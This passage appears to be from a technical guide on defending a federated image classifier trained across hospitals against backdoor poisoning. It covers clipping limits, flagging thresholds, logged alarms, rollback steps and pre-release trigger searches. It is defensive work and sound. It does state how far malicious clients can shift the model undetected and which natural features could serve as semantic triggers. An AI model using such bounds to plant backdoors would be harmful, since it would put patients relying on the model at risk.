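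- **Length:** the server clips all updates to the round's median length. With two malicious hospitals in an average round, they can move the model by at most a tenth of that length. With all six, they can move it by at most 30% of it.
- **Flagged updates:** the server multiplies them by 0.1 and still divides by 20. It rejects a hospital's updates entirely once its cumulative total sets off the alarm.
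- **Threshold movement:** the threshold may rise each round by at most 1% of its starting value, and never above twice the value computed from the trusted group. It may not fall so low that it flags more than 5% of the trusted group's updates.

The last setting protects the threshold with the same safeguards described earlier for the baseline window. Each round, the server records which clients took part, every score and weight it used, and the measurements in this table.

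| What the server logs | When the operator pauses training |
|---|---|
| Threshold and number of flags | Four or more hospitals flagged in one round, or the threshold at its upper limit for ten rounds |
| Flags in the trusted group | More than 10 of its last 200 updates |
| Clipping length and the largest movement it allows | Total possible movement since the last full check exceeds what fine-tuning could erase in the simulation |
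| Accuracy on clean images for each class | A fall of more than five points in any class |
| Trigger search, every 20 rounds | A small pattern sends most images to one class |

If honest hospitals were flagged independently of one another, four or more would be flagged in about one in 1,700 attack-free rounds. Such rounds will be more common in practice, because hospitals with unusual patients tend to be flagged repeatedly. A pause is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there was an attack. New scanners at several hospitals could cause the same jump in scores.

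During a pause, the server adds no updates to the model, and hospitals keep using the last version that passed a full check. The server saves the model every ten rounds, together with the threshold, the baseline window and each hospital's cumulative total. If the operator finds an attack, returning to an earlier model takes four steps:

1. Find the last round in which the suspect's cumulative total was zero, and choose the newest saved model from before that round. If the alarm came in round 236 and the total was last zero in round 174, this is the model from round 170.
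2. Search that model for a trigger and test its accuracy. If it fails, go back further.
3. Restore the threshold and baseline window saved with it. Keeping the later ones would leave the attacker's influence on the threshold in place.
4. Exclude the suspect while the operator investigates, then repeat the lost rounds.

Before release, the operator fine-tunes a copy of the final model on the 2,000 clean images and uses half of the 1,000 test images to choose when to stop. The operator then measures accuracy on the other half and checks the drop in accuracy against a limit agreed in advance, such as three points. Hospitals in the trusted group test the model on their own patients' data, since a small central test set may contain few people with rare conditions.

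The operator then searches the fine-tuned model for triggers. It also plants the simulated backdoors in a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning, again at the largest movement the logs allow, and fine-tunes that copy in the same way. If any simulated backdoor still has an ASR more than five points above its level in a clean model, the operator does not release the fine-tuned model. A trigger search is unlikely to find a semantic backdoor, so the trusted hospitals also check natural features that an attacker might use, such as a particular implant or the markings from one make of scanner. Each hospital keeps the previous release installed so it can switch back if a problem appears later.
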